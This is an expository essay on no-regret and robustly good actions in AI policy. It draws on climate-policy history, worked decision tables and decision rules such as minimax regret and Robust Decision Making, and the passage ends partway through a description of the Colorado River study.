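# No-regret and robustly good actions in AI strategy

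## What calling an action no-regret or robustly good means

A no-regret action has benefits that exceed its costs, compared with a stated baseline, in every scenario considered. A robustly good action remains good across a stated range of scenarios, models or moral views. People who work on AI policy took both terms from climate policy and the study of long-term public decisions. The American policy institute RAND runs a research programme, *Planning and Preparedness*, to find "no regret" investments that would help societies whether or not a new AI risk materialises. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney calls for AI policies that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible". The idea also appeals to people wary of regulation. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, but the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises him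 as favouring "robust" measures that nobody is likely to regret.

The terms are attractive because informed people disagree widely about what is coming, yet a government has to choose one AI policy for all of them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

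In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against waiting to see who is right, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events themselves arrive, when only hurried and blunt responses remain. A minister also shouldn't just choose a favourite date from the credible range. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord's own 80% range for the arrival of AI with such effects runs from three years to a hundred. The essay advises spreading effort across projects, some meant for an early arrival and others for a late one. A no-regret action has to meet a stricter standard, because it must be worth taking whichever date proves right.

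### The terms

The term "transformative AI" predates Ord's use of it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. The definition concerns AI's effects on the world, so a system that won every mathematics prize but left farms, factories and offices unchanged would not qualify.

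A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might go. In one scenario, for example, AI systems take over most AI research in 2028, one company pulls far ahead, and governments find out late. A worldview is a broader, connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop, what the main dangers are and what matters, and it can be compatible with many scenarios. The best-known pair of opposing worldviews comes from two works published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI that automates its own development and then transforms the world within years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change of the kind that followed electricity or the internet. In a later guide to their work, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a person committed to one of these worldviews has trouble even understanding the other.

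Their dispute is an example of deep uncertainty. The DMDU Society, a scholarly association that studies such decisions, says deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the various inputs are, or which consequences matter and how much. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives much the same three-part definition. All three kinds of disagreement can arise over AI. The two camps disagree about whether automated AI research would speed up without limit or stall for lack of real-world data, and they disagree about dates. People who agreed on both could still disagree about how to weigh a lost decade of medical progress against a small chance of catastrophe.

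The remaining two terms concern how to measure an action. An action's baseline is what would happen without it, which usually includes some change. The *Annex II Glossary* (2022) from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a "business-as-usual" scenario as one that assumes no policies beyond those already in place and in which social and economic trends continue. For AI, the equivalent would include current laws and whatever safety testing companies would do anyway.

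The sign of an action is positive if it leaves things better than the baseline and negative if it leaves them worse. The sign can be surprisingly hard to determine. DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* gives the example of AI safety work that makes AI companies complacent and so raises the risk it was meant to lower. A researcher might make a model easier to control, and the company might then deploy it where it would not have dared to before. Anyone who cannot tell which effect is larger faces sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether the action, if it succeeds, makes the outcome better or worse.

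### Three claims from one table

An invented example shows the differences precisely. A government is considering two actions. It could build monitoring capacity, meaning a staff of experts who test new AI models and collect reports from their developers. Or it could impose binding rules now, such as requiring companies to obtain a licence before training a very large model. The figures give the net benefit of each action, compared with doing nothing, in three scenarios.

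| Action | Slow progress | Fast progress, severe risk | Fast progress, mild risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build monitoring capacity | +1 | +5 | +2 |
| Binding rules now | −6 | +40 | −10 |

The figures in each column are measured relative to doing nothing in that scenario, so the top row is all zeros even though doing nothing may end in disaster if the risk is severe. Monitoring helps a little if progress is slow, because officials learn what they are buying and regulating, and more if the risk is severe, because they get some warning. The rules avert much of the harm if the risk is severe. If the risk is mild, they hold back a useful technology, and they hold back more of it when progress is fast (−10) than when it is slow (−6).

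Monitoring is no-regret in the sense that it beats doing nothing in every column of the table. This claim doesn't depend on how likely each column is, so Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept it without changing their forecasts. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures*, a reference page for coastal planners, defines the term in nearly the same way, as benefits that outweigh costs "under every plausible future scenario". It adds that a sea wall helps at once but may encourage people to build houses behind it, which raises the losses in a later flood. So each figure in a table like this one has to include the action's effect on later choices.

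Calling an action low-regret is a weaker claim. A low-regret action does little harm if the feared scenario never happens and helps a good deal if it does. If the monitoring office cost slightly more than it returned in a slow world, so that its first figure were −1, it would no longer be no-regret. It would still be low-regret, because that loss is small compared with its benefit in the severe case. Writers do not reliably keep the two labels apart, so the definition matters more than the label. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* uses "low-regret" for options that yield net benefits under the current climate and a range of future ones, which is close to what Coastal Wiki calls no-regret.

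Binding rules fail both tests because they lose in two of the three scenarios, and the losses are not small. They can only be defended as good in expectation, meaning better than doing nothing on average when the scenarios are weighted by probability. The +40 outweighs the losses if the severe scenario is as likely as each of the others, but not if it has a one in a hundred chance. This third claim can justify far bolder actions than the other two, but it brings back the argument about probabilities that no-regret reasoning was supposed to avoid.

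People often make all three claims for the same policy. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later, through reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection and model testing. They call such proposals "win-win" because they would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, which sounds like a no-regret claim. They also concede that if AI progress levels off, the policies "would mostly be redundant" and taxpayers' money would be wasted. That loss would be small, so the claim becomes a low-regret one. They also make a claim about expected value, arguing that even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would repay it a thousand times over.

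All three claims can be true together, but they need different evidence. A single plausible future in which the policy does net harm would refute the win-win claim. The low-regret claim depends mainly on how small the policy's burden is, and Winter and Bullock are persuasive about at least one item, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The expectation claim depends on the 5% figure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, endorsed the whole package, and the sentence Clark quotes with approval in *Import AI 456* (2026) is a low-regret claim because it compares the modest burden of acting with the potentially catastrophic consequences of failing to act.

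The word "regret" can mislead because decision theorists use it for the gap, in a given scenario, between the result of the chosen action and the result of the best available one. In that sense, a government that only builds monitoring capacity would have a regret of 35 in the severe scenario, where monitoring brings 5 and the rules would have brought 40. Monitoring is still a no-regret action, because the test compares it with doing nothing and ignores better alternatives. Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, use these gaps directly. In machine learning, "no-regret" has an unrelated meaning and describes algorithms whose average loss over many rounds comes to match or beat that of the best single fixed choice.

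### The baseline and the list of scenarios

Written out in full, the no-regret claim has two blanks to fill. An action *a* is no-regret, relative to a baseline *b* and a list of scenarios *S*, when

V(*a*, *s*) > V(*b*, *s*) for every scenario *s* in *S*,

where V is the value of the result. Change *b* or *S* and the same action can pass or fail.

Whether an action counts as no-regret depends first on the baseline. If the binding rules are already law and a legislator proposes to replace them with monitoring, the comparison is with the bottom row of the table. The switch gains 7 in the slow scenario and 12 in the mild one but loses 35 in the severe one, so it is not no-regret, even though the monitoring office itself is unchanged.

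Baselines also change on their own. California and New York now require the leading AI developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks, but as Winter and Bullock point out, the companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily. Such a law achieves a lot compared with no disclosure at all, but less compared with what the companies were already doing, because it mainly prevents them from stopping. An advocate who doesn't state the baseline can claim the larger benefit without anyone noticing.

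The list of scenarios matters at least as much. A person who is certain that progress will be fast and the risk severe can strike out the other two columns, which leaves binding rules with only the +40 and makes them a no-regret action. Two people can therefore sincerely use the term for opposite policies. Adding a scenario can also disqualify an action. In a fourth scenario, the government's tests might miss a dangerous ability, officials might trust the clean result, and a company might release a model it would otherwise have held back. If monitoring scores −8 there, it is no longer no-regret, however well it does elsewhere.

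Adding scenarios to the list can defeat a no-regret claim but never create one, because the action has to win in every scenario listed. With enough imagination, a critic can find a future in which almost any action backfires. Some limit on the list is unavoidable, and Coastal Wiki's definition sets one with the word "plausible". But calling a scenario too implausible to list is a judgement about its probability. No-regret reasoning therefore still needs some agreement about probabilities to decide what goes on the list, though far less than an expected-value argument does.

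Studies in water and transport planning give some evidence of how much the list of scenarios matters in practice. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment on planning an airport. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. McPhail and colleagues also ran their own test on a standard imaginary problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to let into its lake each year for a century without knowing how much the lake can bear. They scored the town's possible strategies against different sets of scenarios. Each strategy's robustness score depended heavily on the set, but the ranking of the strategies changed little.

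The stable ranking is useful to someone choosing among plans, if it holds beyond one invented lake. It gives less support to a no-regret claim, which depends on whether an action's result is above zero in each scenario, not on how the action ranks. An action can remain the best available while its result in one scenario falls from just above zero to just below. In the table, monitoring passes in the slow scenario by only one point.

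"Robustly good" also needs care, because an action can be robust across several kinds of variation. Watney at least specifies one, timelines. A policy might hold up whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2045 and still look bad to someone who thinks the main danger is governments misusing AI, or who weighs present and future people differently. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written for Asterisk by people from both camps, endorses better transparency and auditing, as well as government expertise to track AI, and describes many actions as "sensible in any possible future world". But it compares only two worldviews. Agreement between such distant camps is useful evidence, though "good according to both" would describe it more precisely.

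## No-regret options in climate policy

The idea of no-regret action entered American climate policy before the term did. In January 1989, ten days after George H. W. Bush became president, Secretary of State James Baker spoke to delegates from more than 40 countries at the newly formed IPCC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, Baker said that governments probably should not wait for scientists to resolve every uncertainty, but that the first steps should be worth taking on their own merits. The usual example was energy efficiency, which would cut carbon dioxide emissions and also reduce oil imports and the trade deficit, so the country would gain even if the warming turned out to be slight.

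Bush told the panel much the same a year later, listing "steps that make sense on their own merits", including a revised Clean Air Act and a plan to plant a billion trees a year (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). In June 1990 a working group of the panel agreed on similar wording. Its *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III (Formulation of Response Strategies)* (IPCC, 1990) describes the most effective measures, especially in the short term, as "beneficial for reasons other than climate change and justifiable in their own right". The group's chairman, Frederick Bernthal, was an American assistant secretary of state.

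The policy had its name by the summer of 1991, when C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and David Rivkin published "A 'No Regrets' Environmental Policy" in the journal *Foreign Policy*. Citing that article, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, summarises the policy as choosing, between options that would achieve a goal about equally well, the one that gives more protection against climate change. This is a weaker test than requiring a policy to pay for itself. Opponents of regulation had their own version. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, proposes removing government interventions that discourage cleaner technology, on the grounds that deregulation would be worthwhile even if climate change were no threat.

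These people wanted very different policies, but they all required a no-regret action to be worth taking even if warming turned out to do little harm. This made the idea useful in politics, because a sceptic could vote for home insulation without conceding anything about the climate.

### What the first programmes delivered

*U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett, 2008) compares the forecasts for the American programmes with their results. Optimism about the programmes came partly from a 1991 National Academy of Sciences report, which estimated that the United States could cut or offset 10 to 40% of its 1990 emissions at low cost or even a net saving. Bush's plan of December 1992 mainly listed measures the government was already taking or planning, such as Green Lights, a voluntary programme for efficient lighting. Officials forecast that with these measures emissions would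 rise by 1.4 to 6% from 1990 to 2000, compared with 13% under business as usual, but emissions rose by 14.3%.

Bill Clinton's 1993 plan was more ambitious, with nearly 50 programmes, most of them still voluntary, and a goal of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. By 1997 the administration expected a 13% rise instead, and blamed unexpected economic growth and a Congress that had not fully funded the programmes. Growth mattered more, according to the revised figures. Officials had cut their estimate of the plan's savings by 33 million tonnes of carbon-equivalent, from 109 million to 76 million, while raising their forecast of emissions without the plan by 157 million tonnes.

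The efficient light bulbs may still have been a good purchase. A measure is no-regret if taking it is better than not taking it, so every programme in both plans could have repaid its cost while national emissions kept climbing. The plans failed because worthwhile measures are not necessarily enough to meet a target. Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, had warned of this at the 1989 meeting. The Los Angeles Times reported that he thought efficiency was critically important but insufficient, since fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85% of the world's energy and their use was still growing.

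### Why adaptation planners needed it

Adaptation means adjusting to a changing climate, for example by building higher flood walls or planting different crops. Adaptation planners took up no-regret reasoning because they had a forecasting problem that people cutting emissions did not. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but an engineer designing a drain needs to know how hard it will rain on one town in 2060.

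Often nobody can say how a region's climate will change. *Early Value-for-Money Adaptation* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), a report for the British aid ministry, compares climate projections for Ethiopia in the 2050s. Some show the north becoming wetter and others show it becoming drier. Most benefits of adapting to future change also arrive around mid-century or later, and economists discount distant benefits, so spending on them today tends to look like poor value. Planners also had too many options; an agricultural strategy for Ethiopia began with almost 1,000. Looking for no-regret measures gave them a way to choose some of these without first knowing how the climate would change.

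In the best-known statement of the case, *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the French economist Stéphane Hallegatte argues that engineers cannot design the best structure for one climate model's projection, because new infrastructure will have to cope with a wide range of conditions and better forecasts will probably not arrive in time. The problem is urgent because infrastructure lasts so long. Water systems can last 200 years, transport links 50 to 200 years, and buildings from 25 years to several centuries, according to Hallegatte's 2010 slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*.

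Hallegatte illustrates the problem with Paris. The slides match each city to a place whose present climate resembles the city's projected climate in 2070. In the British Hadley Centre's model, Paris gets the climate of Córdoba in southern Spain. A model from Météo-France, the French weather service, gives a different map from the same emissions assumptions, and Hallegatte's planning example treats the much milder climate of Bordeaux as the other possibility. A building designed for Córdoba is no harder or more expensive to construct than one designed for Paris, but it is difficult to design a building that works in both climates.

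### Five kinds of strategy

Hallegatte recommends five ways of coping with uncertainty about the future climate, the first of which is to choose no-regret measures. Mumbai is a good example because it already floods. Hallegatte compared the losses from a once-in-a-century flood there under several adaptation plans and found that adaptation could reduce direct losses below their current level. A measure that prevents flood damage in today's climate can start repaying its cost in the next bad monsoon, whichever climate model is right.

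Another approach is to prefer reversible choices. A city can lift a ban on flood-plain building after 20 years if the river stays calm, but moving an established neighbourhood is much harder. The cheaper first step can still leave a city with fewer good options later, as Hallegatte's example of Paris shows. Suppose Paris must choose a strategy in 2010 and learns only in 2025 whether its future climate will be mild, like that of Bordeaux, or hot, like that of Córdoba. If it prepares for Bordeaux, it provides air conditioning for vulnerable residents and leaves the buildings alone. This works well if the climate is mild. If the climate is hot, Paris ends up with air conditioning everywhere, high energy bills and a large, late programme of rebuilding. If it prepares for Córdoba from the start, by changing its building standards and layout, it limits the harm in a hot future but wastes its early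 investment in a mild one. Hallegatte attaches no costs to these outcomes, so the example doesn't establish which strategy is better.

Safety margins work where extra capacity is cheap to add during construction. Hallegatte's example is Copenhagen's drains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard drain costs 100, a larger one costs 110, and digging up the street later to replace a drain that proved too small costs 150. Ignoring interest, the larger drain is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 15, so people with very different rainfall forecasts could agree to buy it. The larger drain isn't strictly no-regret, since the extra 10 is wasted if the rain never gets heavier.

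Hallegatte also prefers "soft" financial and institutional measures to concrete structures. A coastal town could rely on storm warnings, evacuation plans and insurance instead of a sea wall. Officials can revise an evacuation plan every year as they learn more, while a wall may stay the same height for a century. Finally, planners can shorten the lifetime of what they build. A house meant to last 30 years requires only a 30-year forecast, which is much easier to make than a 100-year one. Hallegatte's slides give the example of housing in places where hurricanes are common, but add "Building strong" with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, because a cheap house built for a short life may also be more likely to collapse in a storm.

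Only the first of the five strategies is no-regret by the usual definition. The others accept a small loss in some futures to avoid a large one elsewhere, or make a mistake cheaper to correct. Planners have also developed formal methods based on similar ideas, including Robust Decision Making, which tests plans against many simulated futures, and adaptive pathways, such as London's plan for the Thames Estuary.

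### No-regret, low-regret and win-win

According to the IPCC definition quoted by Watkiss and colleagues, a no-regret adaptation option brings net social or economic benefits "irrespective of whether or not anthropogenic climate change occurs". They find general agreement on this definition but none on "low-regret", which has at least four meanings in the literature. It can mean an option that would be no-regret except for some hidden or administrative cost, one that is probably worth doing now and will also help later, a low-cost measure with large benefits if the climate does change, or any measure that is robust or flexible. "Win-win" has no formal definition either, but it usually describes an option with side benefits, such as cleaner air or lower emissions.

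Repairing leaks in a city's water pipes is one of the clearest no-regret options. The utility has already paid to collect and treat the water, so it gains from losing less of it whether the future is wet or dry. But repairs are no-regret only up to a point. After the utility fixes the big leaks, which are cheap to repair for the amount of water saved, the last small ones cost more to find than the water is worth. Watkiss and colleagues make the same point about flood defences, where each additional level of protection costs more and insurance may be cheaper for rare events.

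Hallegatte lists better building norms among the no-regret strategies, but they are harder to classify. According to another slide, stricter norms in Paris would reduce energy use, emissions and the danger from heat waves, which makes them win-win, but would also raise construction costs and rents and leave people with smaller homes. Whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks without climate change depends on how strict the norm is, so we would need to know the specific norm before calling it no-regret.

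An early warning system can be no-regret or low-regret depending on the place. Where cyclones strike every few years, warnings already save lives, so the system is no-regret. Where disasters are rare today, the same system is a modest expense that is useful mainly if storms get worse, so it is better described as low-regret. The label can also depend on the analyst. Watkiss and colleagues report that some analysts call an engineering project low-regret while others call it high-regret, depending on whether they considered future climate change and its uncertainty.

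### Why nobody had already taken the free savings

The oldest objection to no-regret policy is that if a measure really saves money, somebody should already be doing it. Experts whose work the IPCC reviewed in its second assessment, in 1995, disagreed about this objection. But the panel, which by then was using the phrase "no regrets" itself, reported agreement that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10 to 30% above baseline trends over two to three decades, at zero or negative net cost.

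That agreement rested on two kinds of study that gave different answers. Bottom-up studies, which add up the savings from individual technologies, found that rich countries could cut emissions by 20% within two to three decades at almost no cost or at a profit. Top-down studies, which model the economy as a whole, had less optimistic results. Most put the annual effect of only holding emissions at their 1990 level between a gain of 0.5% of GDP and a loss of 2%. When a factory hasn't installed an efficient motor, an engineer counts a potential saving, but an economist is more likely to suspect that the manager knows about a cost the engineer has missed.

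Some options that look no-regret on paper have hidden costs. Watkiss and colleagues give the example of farming methods that protect soil against a harsher climate. Many of these can take some land out of production or demand extra labour at the start, and a poor farmer may be unable to afford either. Other obstacles look more like failures that a government could fix. The farmer may lack credit or information, or may reasonably be afraid to try something new when a failed harvest means hunger. Hallegatte asked why Mumbai had neglected useful flood measures for so long, and suggested badly working capital markets, divided institutions and the weak political position of the people most at risk, in a city where about half the population lived in slums.

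Whether a method is no-regret depends on what stops the farmer from using it. If the farmer is avoiding a real cost, the method was never free. If the farmer simply cannot borrow, the saving exists, but a government has to set up a loan scheme to obtain it, and the cost of the scheme belongs in the calculation. The IPCC likewise asked how far policy could remove such barriers cost-effectively. Where researchers had evaluated efficiency programmes, many found that the benefits exceeded the costs. This is good evidence that some free savings were real, though not that every programme is worth its cost, and governments are more likely to evaluate programmes they run properly. Even measures with a negative net cost need funding first, as the shrinking savings in Clinton's plan show.

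### Harm to other people

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still leave some people worse off. Climate researchers call adaptation "maladaptation" when it unintentionally does harm, by increasing somebody's exposure to climate risks, shifting the danger elsewhere or undermining development. Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how common maladaptation is in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*.

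One study drew on a database of 2,032 articles about climate adaptation around the world and grouped the measures into 24 options, such as nature restoration and insurance. Each option was scored from 1 (harmful) through 2 (neutral) to 4 (very beneficial) on six criteria. Three covered ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions and the potential for systemic change. The other three covered effects on people with low incomes, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. The average score was 2.3, only slightly better than neutral, and every option had some harmful side effect.

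Changing diets and reducing food waste scored highest, at 3.2. Sea walls and other hard coastal defences scored lowest, at 1.0. Reckien and colleagues describe Colombia's coast, where 1,484 hard structures, most of them protecting tourist areas, have caused substantial erosion. Such defences can interrupt the movement of sand along a shore, so a resort keeps its beach while neighbouring villages lose theirs. Insurance also scored low, at 1.4, because poor households often cannot get it. This complicates Hallegatte's advice to prefer soft measures such as insurance to sea walls, because insurance is easy to revise but does not help families who lack it.

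The scores are a limited test of no-regret claims, because a low score does not prove that a measure's total costs exceed its benefits. None of the six criteria directly measures the flood damage that a wall prevents for the population as a whole. On systemic change, the researchers treated small, incremental improvements as the bad end of the scale, so a wall loses points for keeping a town as it is. They weighted all six criteria equally and left gaps in the evidence out of the averages. They also say that no option lies at either end of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.0 for sea walls.

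Reckien and colleagues show that a net benefit can hide losses to some groups. The climate definition of no-regret requires a net benefit to society, so a project can qualify even if fishing villages lose, as long as hotel owners gain more. A planner can sometimes address this by changing the design. Some of the better coastal projects in the study focused on reducing floods in low-income communities. Where redesign isn't possible, the planner can compensate the losers, or at least state plainly who they are.

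### Small steps and larger change

Environmentalists, by contrast, worried that governments would take the easy measures and stop there. After Bush's 1990 speech to the IPCC, they complained about the lack of specific goals for reducing carbon dioxide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*. The 1992 plan partly bore them out, because the administration was using "no regrets" as an upper limit on what it would do. Parker and Blodgett conclude that the plan apparently rested on the presumption that the science was too uncertain to justify anything beyond research and no-regret measures.

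It is harder to show that the small steps caused the lack of larger ones. In February 1989 Bernthal sent a colleague briefing papers that said "We simply cannot wait". Wampler (2015), in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*, found these papers among declassified State Department records and attributes the administration's later retreat to growing business opposition. That opposition would have existed without any no-regret programme. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries. The no-regret plans may have given politicians an excuse to avoid harder choices, or they may have been the most that any president could get.

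The IPCC defended no-regret measures as a beginning. Their savings would help pay for a larger programme, and the emissions they avoided would allow time to learn about the risks and develop new technology. But it also gave reasons to go further, including the chance of serious net damage and risk aversion. For adaptation, Watkiss and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of work from the start: reducing today's losses, designing long-lived projects for the future climate, and preparing early for distant risks. They warn that a government that only reduces today's losses will end up with maladaptation, as when a sea wall encourages building behind it.

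### The conditions that made it workable

No-regret reasoning worked best in climate policy where a measure had immediate benefits. Watkiss and colleagues cite an IPCC estimate that natural disasters already cost low-income countries about 0.3% of GDP on average, and as much as 8% in the worst-hit small countries. Flood warnings can reduce those losses this year, so a finance minister can support them without believing any projection for 2050.

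It also helped when people could measure the result. A factory owner can compare electricity bills from before and after installing a new motor, and governments can rank ways of cutting emissions by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide. Adaptation has no common unit like this. The weather also varies so much that a year without floods after a flood barrier is built may have nothing to do with the barrier. The evidence that no-regret measures work as promised is therefore stronger for energy efficiency than for much of adaptation.

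Planners also needed to know whether a measure would help or harm, even when they did not know how the climate would change. In northern Ethiopia rainfall may rise or fall, but a farmer who loses less grain in storage has more to eat either way. Colombia's sea defences, however, protected the shore in one place and eroded it in another, so a planner could call them no-regret only by ignoring the harm to neighbours.

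## Decision rules for deep uncertainty

A no-regret test can show that a flood warning system or a monitoring office is worth having, but not that it is the best option available. To choose among several options, a government needs a decision rule, which is a method for ranking the options by their results across the scenarios. The best option usually differs from scenario to scenario. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that we therefore can't presume one action is best overall. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, and these can give opposite answers to even a very small problem.

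### Four rules and two winners

The invented government from earlier is choosing between a monitoring office and binding rules for AI companies. Compared with doing nothing, monitoring is worth +1 if progress is slow, +5 if it is fast and the risk is severe, and +2 if it is fast and the risk is mild. Binding rules are worth −6, +40 and −10 in the same three cases.

The most familiar decision rule is to maximise expected value, the average result weighted by probability. Writing p(*s*) for the probability of scenario *s* and V(*a*, *s*) for the value of action *a* in it, the government picks the action with the highest

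EV(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*), summed over all scenarios.

If the three scenarios are equally likely, monitoring averages 2.7 and the binding rules average 8. If the chance of severe risk is *p* and the other two scenarios are equally likely, monitoring averages 1.5 + 3.5*p* and the binding rules average −8 + 48*p*. The binding rules therefore have the higher average when *p* exceeds about 21%. Informed people disagree about whether *p* is above or below that figure, so a decision rule that doesn't depend on *p* is appealing.

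Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, is the simplest of these. The government looks only at the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is best:

choose *a* to maximise min V(*a*, *s*), the lowest value over all scenarios.

The worst results are 0 for doing nothing, +1 for monitoring and −10 for the binding rules, so monitoring wins.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it compares each action with the best one available in the same scenario. The regret of an action is

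R(*a*, *s*) = max V(*a′*, *s*) − V(*a*, *s*),

where the maximum is over all the available actions *a′*. The government then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Action | Regret: slow progress | Regret: fast, severe risk | Regret: fast, mild risk | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 1 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Build monitoring capacity | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Binding rules now | 7 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

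The binding rules never fall more than 12 short of the best choice, while monitoring falls 35 short if the risk is severe. Someone who wants to minimize regret in the decision theorist's sense should therefore choose the binding rules over monitoring, even though monitoring is the "no-regret" action and the binding rules do harm in two of the three scenarios.

The result depends heavily on the binding rules' +40 in the severe scenario. If that were only +15, monitoring's largest regret would be 10 and monitoring would win. The probability of the severe scenario does not affect the result. Even if it were one in a thousand, the binding rules would still win, as long as the scenario stayed on the list.

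Satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon made popular, means looking for a result that is good enough. One version counts scenarios:

choose *a* to maximise the share of scenarios in which V(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the lowest acceptable result. If good enough means at least +1, monitoring passes in all three scenarios and the binding rules in one. If it means at least +10, monitoring never passes and the binding rules still pass in one. The government has escaped the argument about probabilities, but now it has to argue about *t*.

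None of the four decision rules ever ranks monitoring below doing nothing, which is what a no-regret finding establishes. The finding doesn't identify the best action, but it is still useful because monitoring and binding rules need not compete. If the government can do both and their benefits simply add up, the combination is worth −5, +45 and −8, which is better than binding rules alone in every scenario. Ministers could then set up the monitoring office at once while they continue to debate the binding rules. They have to choose between the two only if both need the same money, staff or political goodwill.

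### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known flaw. Suppose we add a third action, a large subsidy to accelerate AI development. It is worth 0 if progress is slow, −30 if the risk is severe and +50 if progress is fast and the risk is mild. Minimax regret would not choose the subsidy, because in the severe scenario it is worth 70 less than the binding rules.

Yet the proposal changes which option wins. The best possible result in the mild scenario is now +50, so regret there rises from 12 to 60 for the binding rules and from 0 to 48 for monitoring. The government now prefers monitoring because its largest regret is 48, against 60 for the binding rules, although neither option has changed. A lobbyist opposed to the binding rules could defeat them by proposing a subsidy that nobody intends to adopt. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, since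 they score each option only on its own results.

The switch has some merit, because a government that adopts the binding rules in a mild world gives up more if the subsidy is really available. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) quotes a similar defence from researchers at RAND, who say that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that adding a losing option shouldn't change the winner. They seem right about public policy, where people can add options to the list for tactical reasons.

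Climate economists still use minimax regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the economy and the climate, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. It also notes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines expected value with minimax regret. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model and uses minimax regret only across different model structures, where experts cannot agree on probabilities. Under this approach, the most robust policy cuts emissions faster.

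### Robust Decision Making

Real policies have far more than three possible futures, and nobody can fill in the table by hand. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a way to do it using computer models whose predictions nobody trusts. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND around 2000, after a long argument there about combat simulations. In April 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the coming war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there were two months to do the analysis. The modellers declined because they said their models were meant to give insight, and the sceptics questioned how useful insight from an untrustworthy model could be.

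Lempert's robust decision making (RDM) uses models to test plans. In a conventional analysis, experts first agree on how likely various futures are and then calculate the best policy. RDM starts with a proposed policy, often the one already in force. Analysts meet with decision-makers and other stakeholders to list their goals, possible actions and the uncertainties they cannot control. The analysts then run a model of the problem hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record whether the policy meets its goals.

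RDM researchers next look for what the failures have in common. A statistical program picks out the few conditions that best separate the runs where the plan succeeds from those where it fails, such as a long drought combined with rising demand. This step, called scenario discovery, builds scenarios from the conditions under which the plan fails. In ordinary scenario planning, people write two or three stories about the future and test their plan against each, so the result depends on what they happen to imagine.

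The group then revises the policy to address those weaknesses, often by adding measures that start only when a warning sign appears, and the analysts rerun the model. When several reasonable strategies remain, the analysts show what each gains and gives up in different futures, and the decision-makers choose. They can also start again with new goals or options.

Identifying the conditions that would cause failure first can make scientists' job easier. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives a simplified example based on Boston's reservoirs. Analysts work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would leave the city with less than a 95% chance of meeting its full water demand in a given year. Climate scientists then have to judge only whether the future will be too dry or wet enough, rather than forecast the climate in detail. But "too dry" covers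 both slight and disastrous shortages.

RDM doesn't require any particular decision rule, and Helgeson observes that applied methods of this sort often lack a recognisable one. Analysts commonly look for a strategy with small regret in a wide range of futures. This combines regret with satisficing, and it prevents a single extreme future from determining the choice the way the severe scenario did under minimax regret.

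### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages its dams, began a study with the seven states that share the river, and used RDM to find where their plans might fail. The analysts combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the system, to make 23,508 futures. They simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060 in each future.

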